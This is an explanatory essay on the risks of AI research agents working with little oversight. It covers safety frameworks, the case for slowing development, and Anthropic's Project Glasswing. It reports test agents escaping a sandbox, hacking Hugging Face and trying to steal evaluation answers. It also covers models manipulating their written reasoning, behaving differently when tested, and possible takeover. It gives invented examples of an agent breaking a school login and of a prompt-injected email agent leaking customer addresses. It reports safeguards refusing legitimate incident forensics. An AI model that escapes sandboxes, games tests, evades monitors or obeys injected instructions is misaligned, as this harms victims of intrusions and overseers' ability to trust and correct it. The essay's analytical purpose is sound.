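# Hacking, misuse and biological weapons: the risks of AI research systems that work with little human oversight

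## What an unattended AI research system is and what people fear from it

An AI agent is an AI model that has tools and a goal, and that chooses and carries out its own steps. The tools may be a web browser, an email account, a set of files or a program that runs code. A chatbot produces text for a person to act on. If someone wants to move a dentist's appointment, a chatbot will give advice, but an agent with access to the calendar and the booking page will move the appointment. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it released in September 2026, lists uses that include filling in online forms, updating customer records, doing research online, and installing and testing software.

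An agent works unattended when it runs for hours or days without a person approving the individual steps. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wants to build an automated AI researcher, an agent or team of agents that plans and runs research projects while people set only the goals. Such a system could make science faster and cheaper. It would also have computer skills and scientific knowledge, and would work for long periods without supervision. People fear that it might break into other computers, that criminals or hostile states might use it or take control of it, and that it might help someone make a biological weapon.

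### From research intern to researcher

In autumn 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted AI systems at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced AI research by March 2028, The Information reported at the time. On 6 September 2026, the company announced that it had reached the intern goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person several days. The target for the full researcher is still March 2028.

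OpenAI divides research work into six phases, using a breakdown borrowed from the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing the idea, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing the results, and communicating them. An intern can do much of the building, running and analysing once somebody has said what is needed. OpenAI's staff still set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and choose whether to scale up, pause or release a system. They also still had to step in on over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

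An automated researcher would also make some of the decisions, though it is unclear how many. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI describes a researcher working "under human supervision". Neither description makes clear how often a person would look at the work between the goal and the result, and much of the danger depends on that.

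The research these systems do includes AI research. If models design better models, which then design even better ones, the process is called recursive self-improvement. OpenAI says moving in this direction could benefit safety, because automated research could help make AI systems behave as intended and could build defences against dangerous agents. The company concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

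### Pachocki's account of the risks

Pachocki described the project to MIT Technology Review in Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (20 March 2026). The finished system would consist of many agents working together on problems in mathematics, physics, biology and chemistry, and even in economics and politics. Pachocki expected people to go on setting the goals, but he also foresaw something like "a whole research lab in a data center", as The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* quotes him. In his own work, AI now did experiments over a weekend that had once taken him a week of coding, but he still would not let it design a complex system alone.

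He said an automated researcher could do harm if it got out of control, was hacked, or misunderstood its instructions. All three can happen to a company with good intentions. Heaven adds cyberattacks and engineered pathogens, which involve people who want to do harm and would use a capable system to help them.

Pachocki proposed monitoring and isolating such systems for the time being. The usual way to isolate them is a sandbox, a computing environment where an agent can write and run programs. The sandbox is meant to keep anything the agent does, including mistakes and attacks, from affecting outside systems.

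Of all forms of monitoring, OpenAI has relied most on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means checking the reasoning a model writes down while it works for signs of unwanted behaviour. Pachocki (2026) explains why this should work in *An Alien Mind*, an essay he published six months after the interview. OpenAI rewards a model in training for the outcome of its reasoning and tries not to influence the reasoning directly, so training gives the model no direct incentive to leave a bad plan out of what it writes.

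Both remedies looked weaker by the time he wrote that essay. OpenAI's evaluations indicated that it could rely less and less on models' written reasoning, because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

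Pachocki's other worry in March would arise even if the system worked perfectly. A handful of people with a data centre could do what now takes a large organisation, and The Decoder quotes him as saying the result would be "extremely concentrated power that's in some ways unprecedented". Large undertakings have always needed many people, any of whom could object or resign, and an automated workforce would remove that check.

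### Three meanings of "hacking"

When Pachocki spoke of the system getting hacked, he meant an attack on the agent, but in other discussions "hacking" means an attack by the agent. In that second sense, it matters a great deal whether anybody asked the agent to attack. Three invented examples show the difference.

**An agent breaks in without being asked.** A mother asks her agent to find out which teacher her son will have next year. The school has not published the class lists, so the agent gets past the login on the staff website and reads them there. The mother did not know it would do this.

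**A person directs an agent to attack.** A tenant in a dispute with his landlord tells an agent to break into the landlord's email and copy every message about the flat. The agent does what its user wants, and the user is the wrongdoer.

**An outsider hijacks someone else's agent.** Hijacking means taking over the agent or feeding it instructions. For example, a florist might let an agent answer the shop's email. A stranger sends what looks like an order but includes instructions for the agent, and the agent replies with the customers' home addresses.

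A safeguard against one of these problems may not prevent another. Checking who the customers are might have stopped the tenant, but the mother and the florist would have passed any check. The mother's agent needed better training, or a barrier between it and the staff website. The florist needed an agent that could not send out the address list on the basis of an email alone. An automated researcher would be exposed to all three problems, because it runs code, has access to valuable systems and reads material written by outsiders.

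### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to cause, as in the tenant's attack. Misalignment is when a system pursues something its developers and users did not want, as in the break-in at the school. Hijacking is usually misuse too, although the person misusing the agent is not its owner. Most of the concern about biological weapons is about misuse, where somebody wants the weapon and people disagree about how much an AI system would help.

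Developers plan for these two dangers separately. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before GPT-6 Astra came out, distinguishes malicious people using the model from the model taking unauthorised actions with no malicious user involved. OpenAI notes that only unauthorised actions are a danger during development inside the company as well as after release. An automated researcher would do much of its work inside the company, long before any customer could misuse it.

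An AI can be misaligned even when it pursues the goal it was given. Pachocki separates goal alignment, whether an AI tries to achieve its assigned goal, from value alignment, whether it holds to principles such as honesty when instructions are unclear or conflict. The agent that broke into the school website did well on goal alignment but badly on value alignment. Training agents to be more persistent would make such failures more likely.

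Pachocki also expects the line between misuse and misalignment to blur. He argues that an agent trained and instructed to do harm is likely to go beyond what its operator intended. After breaking into the landlord's email, the tenant's agent might also break into the landlord's bank account. The tenant would be guilty of the first intrusion, but responsibility for the second would be much harder to assign.

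### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards. Developers set these thresholds to agree on precautions before a model needs them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with published policies of this kind.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. It addresses only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The table paraphrases the thresholds and adds the ratings that EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November 2026.

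| Area | High | Critical | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, completes the whole process of making a threat without human intervention | High |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Critical |
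| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research: a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | High |

The biological thresholds depend on uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with AI than with other available resources. OpenAI measures it against the tools that existed in 2021. A model that only repeats what a search engine would have found that year provides no uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

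A model at the High level needs security controls while OpenAI develops it. A model that reaches High in biology or cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misuse before release. At the Critical level, safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. An automated researcher that outperformed human scientists would meet the Critical definition for self-improvement, so OpenAI is working towards a system that, under its own rules, is too dangerous to develop without safeguards it has yet to specify.

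According to the framework, cybersecurity also matters to all the other dangers, because a model that can get around sandboxes and monitoring could undermine OpenAI's ability to track them.

OpenAI first applied the Critical rating in September 2026, to GPT-6 Astra. It had slowed the model's development but not stopped it. Smaller training runs continued under tighter controls, while the largest stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI then judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It was up to the company to decide whether this amounted to the halt described in the framework, as it writes the thresholds, runs the tests and decides how to act on the results. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the revision had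 begun. The November ratings still used High and Critical.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) defines several Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the level for cyberattacks when it helps attackers enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is similar, but concerns people with low to medium resources. Another level describes a model very close to an automated researcher, which can do all the work of any Google team devoted to improving AI, at about the same cost. A lower, "tracked" level covers models that understand their own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out that they would significantly undermine human control.

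Google DeepMind and OpenAI differ most in what happens before release. Under Google DeepMind's rules, a model that reaches a misuse threshold needs safeguards against misuse only when it goes to outside users. For the research thresholds, the requirement also covers high-risk use inside the company, but development may continue. OpenAI's Critical level applies to development itself. Google DeepMind may also consider that a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer followed it, the least careful company would set the standard for all of them.

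### Where people disagree

Some researchers and officials want to restrict and slow such systems until developers can show that they control them. Others want to give defenders capable agents early, so that they can repair weaknesses before attackers find them. Still others think the dangers are overstated, because agents still depend heavily on people and because carrying out a harmful plan takes much more than making one. One person can hold more than one of these views. Pachocki, for example, hopes for voluntary slowdowns but thinks the best argument for training stronger models quickly is the need for defences against other AI. Kahn calls this position circular.

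Six questions divide them:

- Can developers contain and watch an unattended agent?
- Do agents help attackers more than defenders?
- How much does AI help people towards biological weapons, beyond what they could manage without it?
- What changes when AI also runs the laboratory?
- Can companies keep the riskier capabilities for trusted users, when anyone can download some capable models and run them privately?
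- What rules should governments adopt, and would those rules reach systems that a company uses only internally?

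## The case for restricting and slowing such systems

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), by the blogger thezvi, reprints it in full. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", and see a real risk that AI would then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They say that society may need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

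The AI workers want to be able to pause later, with an outside body checking that every company complies, but they are not asking anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause".

The letter's signatories include Pachocki, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The published total had reached 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape its wording. Most employees did not sign. On the first day, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and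 1.9% at Google and Google DeepMind, according to a count quoted by thezvi that uses staff numbers from LinkedIn. Some of the others may disagree with the letter, and some may not have heard of it in time.

The signatories also differ on whether AI development should slow down. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. His colleague Dean Ball does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

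### Paul Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano wants AI companies to act now. He heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works to make advanced AI do what people want, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave three public lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the sentence he called his most important, which says there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems with their own goals would run things as humans do today, and that a president who tried to stop them would have no more success than a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

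Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. The higher figure includes cases where the AI never tries to do so.

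These are one expert's judgements, and nobody can check them against past takeovers. His proposal is easier to assess. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a very powerful system while it was still improving itself, and the company that built it could no longer risk slowing down, even if it saw its own models going wrong. This argument depends only on the secrets being valuable and poorly protected.

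Christiano mainly fears AI that acts against everyone's wishes. The case for restricting automated researchers also includes the danger from people who would use them to do harm, and it rests on four arguments.

### Agents remove people who could object

1. Large harmful projects have needed many people.
2. Some of those people refuse to help, or report what they know, and this stops some of the projects.
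3. Agents can do most of the work without refusing or reporting anything.

Therefore, agents will allow more large harmful projects to succeed.

A haulage company that wants to fake its drivers' rest records needs clerks to change the files and managers to ignore it, and any of them might call the regulator. If AI agents keep the records, the owner may not need anyone's help.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki repeats his worry from March about power in the hands of a few people. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, cite a broader version of the argument, which is that rulers and companies have to share power partly because they need other people's labour, thinking and consent. If AI supplies the labour and the thinking, people have less influence when they strike or take their custom elsewhere.

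The argument applies best to governments and companies, whose staff did not take their jobs to commit crimes. A terrorist group chooses members who share its aims, so it has fewer potential objectors. But these systems would give it extra labor and leave it with fewer people who might inform on it.

The claim that agents will work without refusing or reporting needs evidence. Developers train their models to turn down harmful requests, and a company that runs an agent on its own servers can see what customers ask it to do. Such an agent might refuse more reliably than a clerk who is afraid of losing his job. Both checks disappear if a user can run a capable model privately and train it not to refuse. They may also fail if the wrongdoers run the AI company.

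There is little evidence yet on how far AI can replace an organisation. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges, with low confidence, that there is a "realistic possibility" that AI-enabled coordination will make catastrophic terrorist attacks more frequent, more successful and more severe.

### One system does the work of several specialists

1. A complicated project needs knowledge, planning, purchases and practical work.
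2. Different people have usually supplied these, and a project can fail if one of them is missing.
3. An AI research system can supply all of them.

Therefore, people will be able to carry out dangerous projects that they could not have managed before.

This argument is about ability, so it would hold even if nobody ever refused to help. A person with a dangerous idea may have the scientific knowledge or the organisational skill to carry it out, but not both. Finding a partner with the missing skill takes time and attracts attention.

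King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes how the parts of automated research are being combined. King's team built Adam, a robot system that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to test them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and revised its conclusions. King distinguishes an assistant, which helps with single tasks under close direction, from an agentic system, which plans and carries out research on a computer. A self-driving laboratory chooses and runs physical experiments within a set field. An "AI Scientist", in King's sense, combines scientific knowledge, hypotheses, experiments and interpretation, with some degree of independence.

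King is enthusiastic about such machines and expects them to make science faster and cheaper. But the survey also includes a warning that they could "connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions". Without such a machine, a scientist who has a bad idea normally has to explain it to the people who order the materials and do the work. King recommends thorough testing, complete records, accountability and governance, so the survey supports restrictions more than a slowdown.

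It is doubtful that one system can supply everything. King thinks people can already automate the separate parts of science but still need to integrate them. Human scientists are still better at tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. An agent may be able to fill in an order form, but the seller can still ask questions or refuse.

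A system could be dangerous without doing everything, because it only has to supply what its user lacks. A skilled technician might need a plan, while a good planner might need someone to explain why an experiment failed. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* expresses moderate confidence that AI-assisted planning will add to the danger from catastrophic terrorism, and less confidence about coordination. It calls the effect on biological terrorism particularly uncertain. Only trials with real people can show how much AI helps there.

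### An agent may exceed its orders

1. Developers cannot be sure that an agent's good behaviour will carry over to situations it did not meet in training.
2. If someone trains and instructs an agent to do harm, its bad behaviour is likely to carry over to new situations.
3. The person in charge may be unable to predict or stop this.

Therefore, misuse can cause much more harm than anybody intended.

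Pachocki's prediction that misuse and misalignment will blur together rests on this argument. Companies that plan for the two dangers separately might consider a petty criminal a small risk because he only wants money, and be wrong about what his agent will do.

Pachocki has doubts about whether models will behave well because both of the main ways that developers train for good behaviour can fail. One is to reward a model for following written principles. This works well on average, but the model may behave badly in situations that its training did not cover. The other is to give the model material that encourages it to think in a well-behaved way. Later training on very hard tasks can undo this, because the model learns to twist its good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

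The break-in at Hugging Face illustrates part of the argument, because OpenAI's models went far outside their assigned task. OpenAI was measuring their cybersecurity skills, and they were trying to steal the answers, Nolan reports. According to Pachocki, the models did not try to trick people into helping them, but he expects some future agents to be less restrained and to get people's cooperation by bargaining, trickery or blackmail.

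Christiano similarly warned in a lecture that an AI system trying to avoid human control could recruit allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government then tried to shut the system down, the public might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or a technology company.

The claim about agents trained to do harm needs evidence most, because Pachocki's essay gives no experimental evidence for it. The models that attacked Hugging Face had no malicious operator, so the attack shows only that an agent can exceed its task. Researchers could test the claim more directly by giving agents a limited harmful task in a sealed environment and counting how often the agents exceed it. They would also need to give similar agents a harmless task for comparison.

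If AI agents ignore their orders, that might deter some attackers. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable and adaptable tools. An agent that ignores its orders is a poor weapon for anyone with a definite plan, though a reckless attacker may not care.

Pachocki believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He reports progress, and considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in. But he worries that models may become more capable faster than they become safer. He hopes companies will voluntarily slow down until they share safety standards, which he wants governments or outside auditors to enforce.

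### People cannot review everything

1. Agents work faster, and in greater numbers, than people can review.
2. An agent can do serious harm before anybody looks at its work.
3. Automatic checks are not good enough to take the place of human review.

Therefore, companies should limit what agents do to an amount that people can supervise.

OpenAI's own figures show how quickly agents' work is growing. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human labour, according to Kahn. This work was spread very unevenly among researchers. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day to run agents, while researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Someone at that level could read only a small part of what the agents produced.

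People also have fewer chances to notice that something is wrong. Several OpenAI teams stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents now handle many of those problems. However, people still often have to step in on longer tasks.

In the Hugging Face case, human review came too late. Nolan reports that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion, and reported it to the police or other authorities, days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests. The delay shows that OpenAI missed something important, but not that it had too few reviewers for the amount of work.

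Most of the disagreement is about automatic checks. Banks use software to pick out suspicious card payments instead of having a person read every one, and AI companies can similarly use other models to watch their agents. If those monitors work, agents can safely do far more than people could review, but adding more monitors of the same kind will not help much if agents learn to get past them.

Testing agents before they start work may not show that they are safe either. According to Gibbs, Christiano said in Toronto that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour. A Google DeepMind employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier", and whom thezvi names as Xerxes, wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but not "whether it will keep behaving well when it matters". He wants the option of a slowdown until researchers can test for that too.

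### What 272 experts expected

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025. Participants judged the severity only of risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

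The experts considered one future in which organisations and governments carry on with their existing practices, and another in which they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average chance of a catastrophe by 2030 for four of the five risks the experts rated most severe.

| Risk | Existing practices | Practical efforts to reduce risk |
|---|---|---|
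| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from what AI can do, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident. The categories overlap, so the two figures can't be added together. Of all the experts, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks among the three risks that worried them most, more than chose any other risk.

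The 21% chance of catastrophe includes sufficiently expensive cyberattacks, so it should not be read as the chance that a million people will die. The experts may also be more worried than most of their colleagues, since some volunteered for the survey. All of them judged the severity of risks in their own fields, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme events much higher odds than people with a record of accurate forecasting do.

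The paper describes its results as consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which allows for a tenfold difference. Even a tenth of 21% would be about 2%, a very high chance of a catastrophe within five years. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose criticism of the letter "Pacing the Frontier" thezvi reprints, makes a similar point about AI destroying civilisation. He argues that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. He thinks the letter is much too mild. But closing a bridge mainly delays travellers, while slowing AI could also delay medicines and defences against other AI.

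The survey supports taking action more strongly than it supports slowing down specifically. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work and left "practical efforts" vague, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies. On average, the experts still expected such efforts to cut the risk from weapons and cyberattacks by almost half. They answered before the break-in at Hugging Face, and some might give different odds today.

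The findings fit the letter's argument about competition. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer who slows down for safety bears the whole burden, while everyone shares the benefit. That is why the signatories want rules that apply to every company at once.

### How a first major attack might come about

In the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and Antonia Juelich imagine that terrorists have used AI in a major cyber, biological or chemical attack, and work out which decisions led to it. Casper is also one of the Delphi study's many contributing authors, so the two works are not entirely independent.

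Casper and colleagues ask which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack at each stage of a model's life. Developers choose how to train and test a model, and what protections to release it with. Distributors make models available to the public and can choose what to host and for whom. Governments decide what to require of both. An attack might need failures by more than one of these groups. For example, a developer might release a model with weak protections, and a distributor might keep offering it after learning of the problem, in a country with no law against either.

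This way of thinking helps because developers, distributors and governments can correct their mistakes before anyone attacks. A government can find out today whether a company tests its models, whereas police may never learn of a terrorist's plans in time. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports a warning that companies must act now.

The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may happen. After a real attack, investigators could compare it with these and see which of the suspected mistakes had mattered. Until then, the predictions remain untested. Even if all nine were correct, a government could not use them to estimate how likely an attack is, because they only concern how one would happen.

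Other researchers expect a more gradual change. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that extremists will take up AI as it becomes part of everyday software, that the effects will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", and that propaganda and recruitment will be among the most important uses. Some groups already use AI for more than propaganda. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, has made AI part of its combat and daily operations. This shows that an armed group will adopt AI when it is useful, but it is still far from the kind of AI-enabled attack described in the pre-mortem.

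## The case for giving defenders capable agents early

If armed groups take up AI whenever it becomes useful to them, a careful company may not protect anybody by holding back. Some people conclude that it is safest to give defenders strong agents before attackers have anything as good. An agent that can find a weakness in a hospital's software can also help the hospital repair it, as long as the hospital acts before an attacker does.

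### How the argument works

The argument starts from the claim that dangerous capabilities will spread whatever any one company does. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) makes this claim about the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that the company announced in April 2026 and withheld from general release. Anthropic attributes the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws to its skill at programming and reasoning. Any company that builds a model good enough at programming should therefore expect it to be good at hacking too.

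In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models similar to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already close on ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can turn known flaws into working attacks. It succeeded on 120 of the 898 tasks, compared with 157 for Mythos Preview, according to results that the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026).

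Defenders who find flaws first can repair them before attackers use them. Repairing the flaws that Mythos Preview found only helps, however, if attackers' models would otherwise have found the same ones. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Early repairs therefore do deprive attackers of flaws they could have used, but a flaw that nobody repairs will not stay secret for long.

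Delay therefore reduces safety. If attackers and defenders get equally good agents on the same day, they start searching the same software for flaws at the same time, and an attacker needs only one that nobody has repaired. A company that withholds its best model while rivals catch up wastes the time in which defenders could have been ahead.

Pachocki goes further and treats defence as the best reason for training stronger models quickly. He says the world is in "a narrow window" for using the best available models to secure critical systems, and that it will later need powerful, aligned AI to stop rogue agents in real time. But he says this must not become "an excuse for recklessness", and calls the idea of racing ahead at all costs absurd.

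Giving a hospital access to an existing model is much easier to justify than training a stronger one. Access creates some risk of leaks and misuse, but training a stronger model creates a new capability that others may copy or steal.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the main attempt so far to give defenders a head start. A draft announcement of Mythos, leaked in March and quoted by Fortune (2026), warned of coming models that could exploit flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders". On 7 April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

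Participants were to search for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Early on, the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. After the preview, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Partners agreed to share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days.

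Anthropic has since widened access several times:

| Date in 2026 | Who received access | Model | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations | Mythos Preview | For defensive work, with credits from Anthropic |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries | Mythos Preview | Each must first meet Anthropic's security requirements |
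| 21 August | Customers on Claude Enterprise plans | Mythos 5, through a code-scanning product | Customers scan their own code and get a list of flaws and suggested repairs |
| 6 October | Security professionals who pass Anthropic's checks | Mythos 5.1 | Three levels of access, with Glasswing members moving to the highest |

The June group included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic estimates that, for most of its partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people.

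In August, Anthropic changed its approach. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from users who can instruct the model directly. A customer who can only receive a suggested repair has far less opportunity to misuse the model. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into products that hospitals and utilities already use.

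Most defenders did not get a head start. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, but only about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview in June. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that some of them had spent two months lobbying for it. A few well-chosen recipients can still protect many others. If the maker of a popular accounting program fixes a flaw, every shop that installs the update is safer.

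### Somebody has to make and install the repairs

Somebody has to write the update, and the shop has to install it. In a May progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that finding flaws had become much easier, so progress now depended on how fast people could check, report and repair them. Volunteers maintain many open-source programs, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so they had time to write repairs. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average.

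Security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic would not release details. By late November, Anthropic had found 5,087 flaws in open-source projects and confirmed fixes for 629, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

Those figures leave out much of the work because, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. If Microsoft or Cisco quietly repairs its own products, the repairs don't appear in Anthropic's public list. This is a fair reply to critics who judge the project by that list, but it also means outsiders cannot confirm how much the partners have repaired.

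Companies can repair flaws faster when they find them in their own code, because they do not have to persuade an outside volunteer to do the work. Anthropic's customers used one of its publicly available models to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

From January 2027, Anthropic will also normally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them to maintainers, instead of 90, because it no longer expects the flaws to stay secret for months. It accepts that some will take longer to repair, including those in critical infrastructure. A power company, for example, may be unable to shut down its control system whenever an update arrives. The head start may therefore help least in some of the places where an attack would do the most harm.

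This is a good reason to provide money and staff along with the model. Anthropic said in June that it would shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them, and in August it announced $35 million in credits for open-source security.

### Do safeguards get in defenders' way?

Some defenders complain that they cannot use the strongest models even when they have access to them. Hugging Face had this problem in July, when it was investigating the break-in and did not yet know that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

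According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to use leading commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

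Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the login details in the records never left the company.

A similar problem had come up earlier. Graham Helton, who writes about security testing, described in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026) how he ran into Anthropic's new safeguards in April. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, its head of product management told Axios that the company was being deliberately cautious and that the model might refuse some legitimate security work.

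People drew different lessons from the July case. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do anyway. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him and Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which depends on open models. Delangue says defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open models are the fastest way to supply them. Willison sees a risk that restrictions meant to make people safer are making them less safe. He puts much of the blame on the US government, which used export controls in June to block Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

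Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack, but wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

The case is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct an investigator, but it is little evidence of whether they obstruct criminals. The intruder was a model whose safeguards OpenAI had reduced for a test. A criminal using the public version would have faced those safeguards, though he could also have downloaded GLM-5.2 instead.

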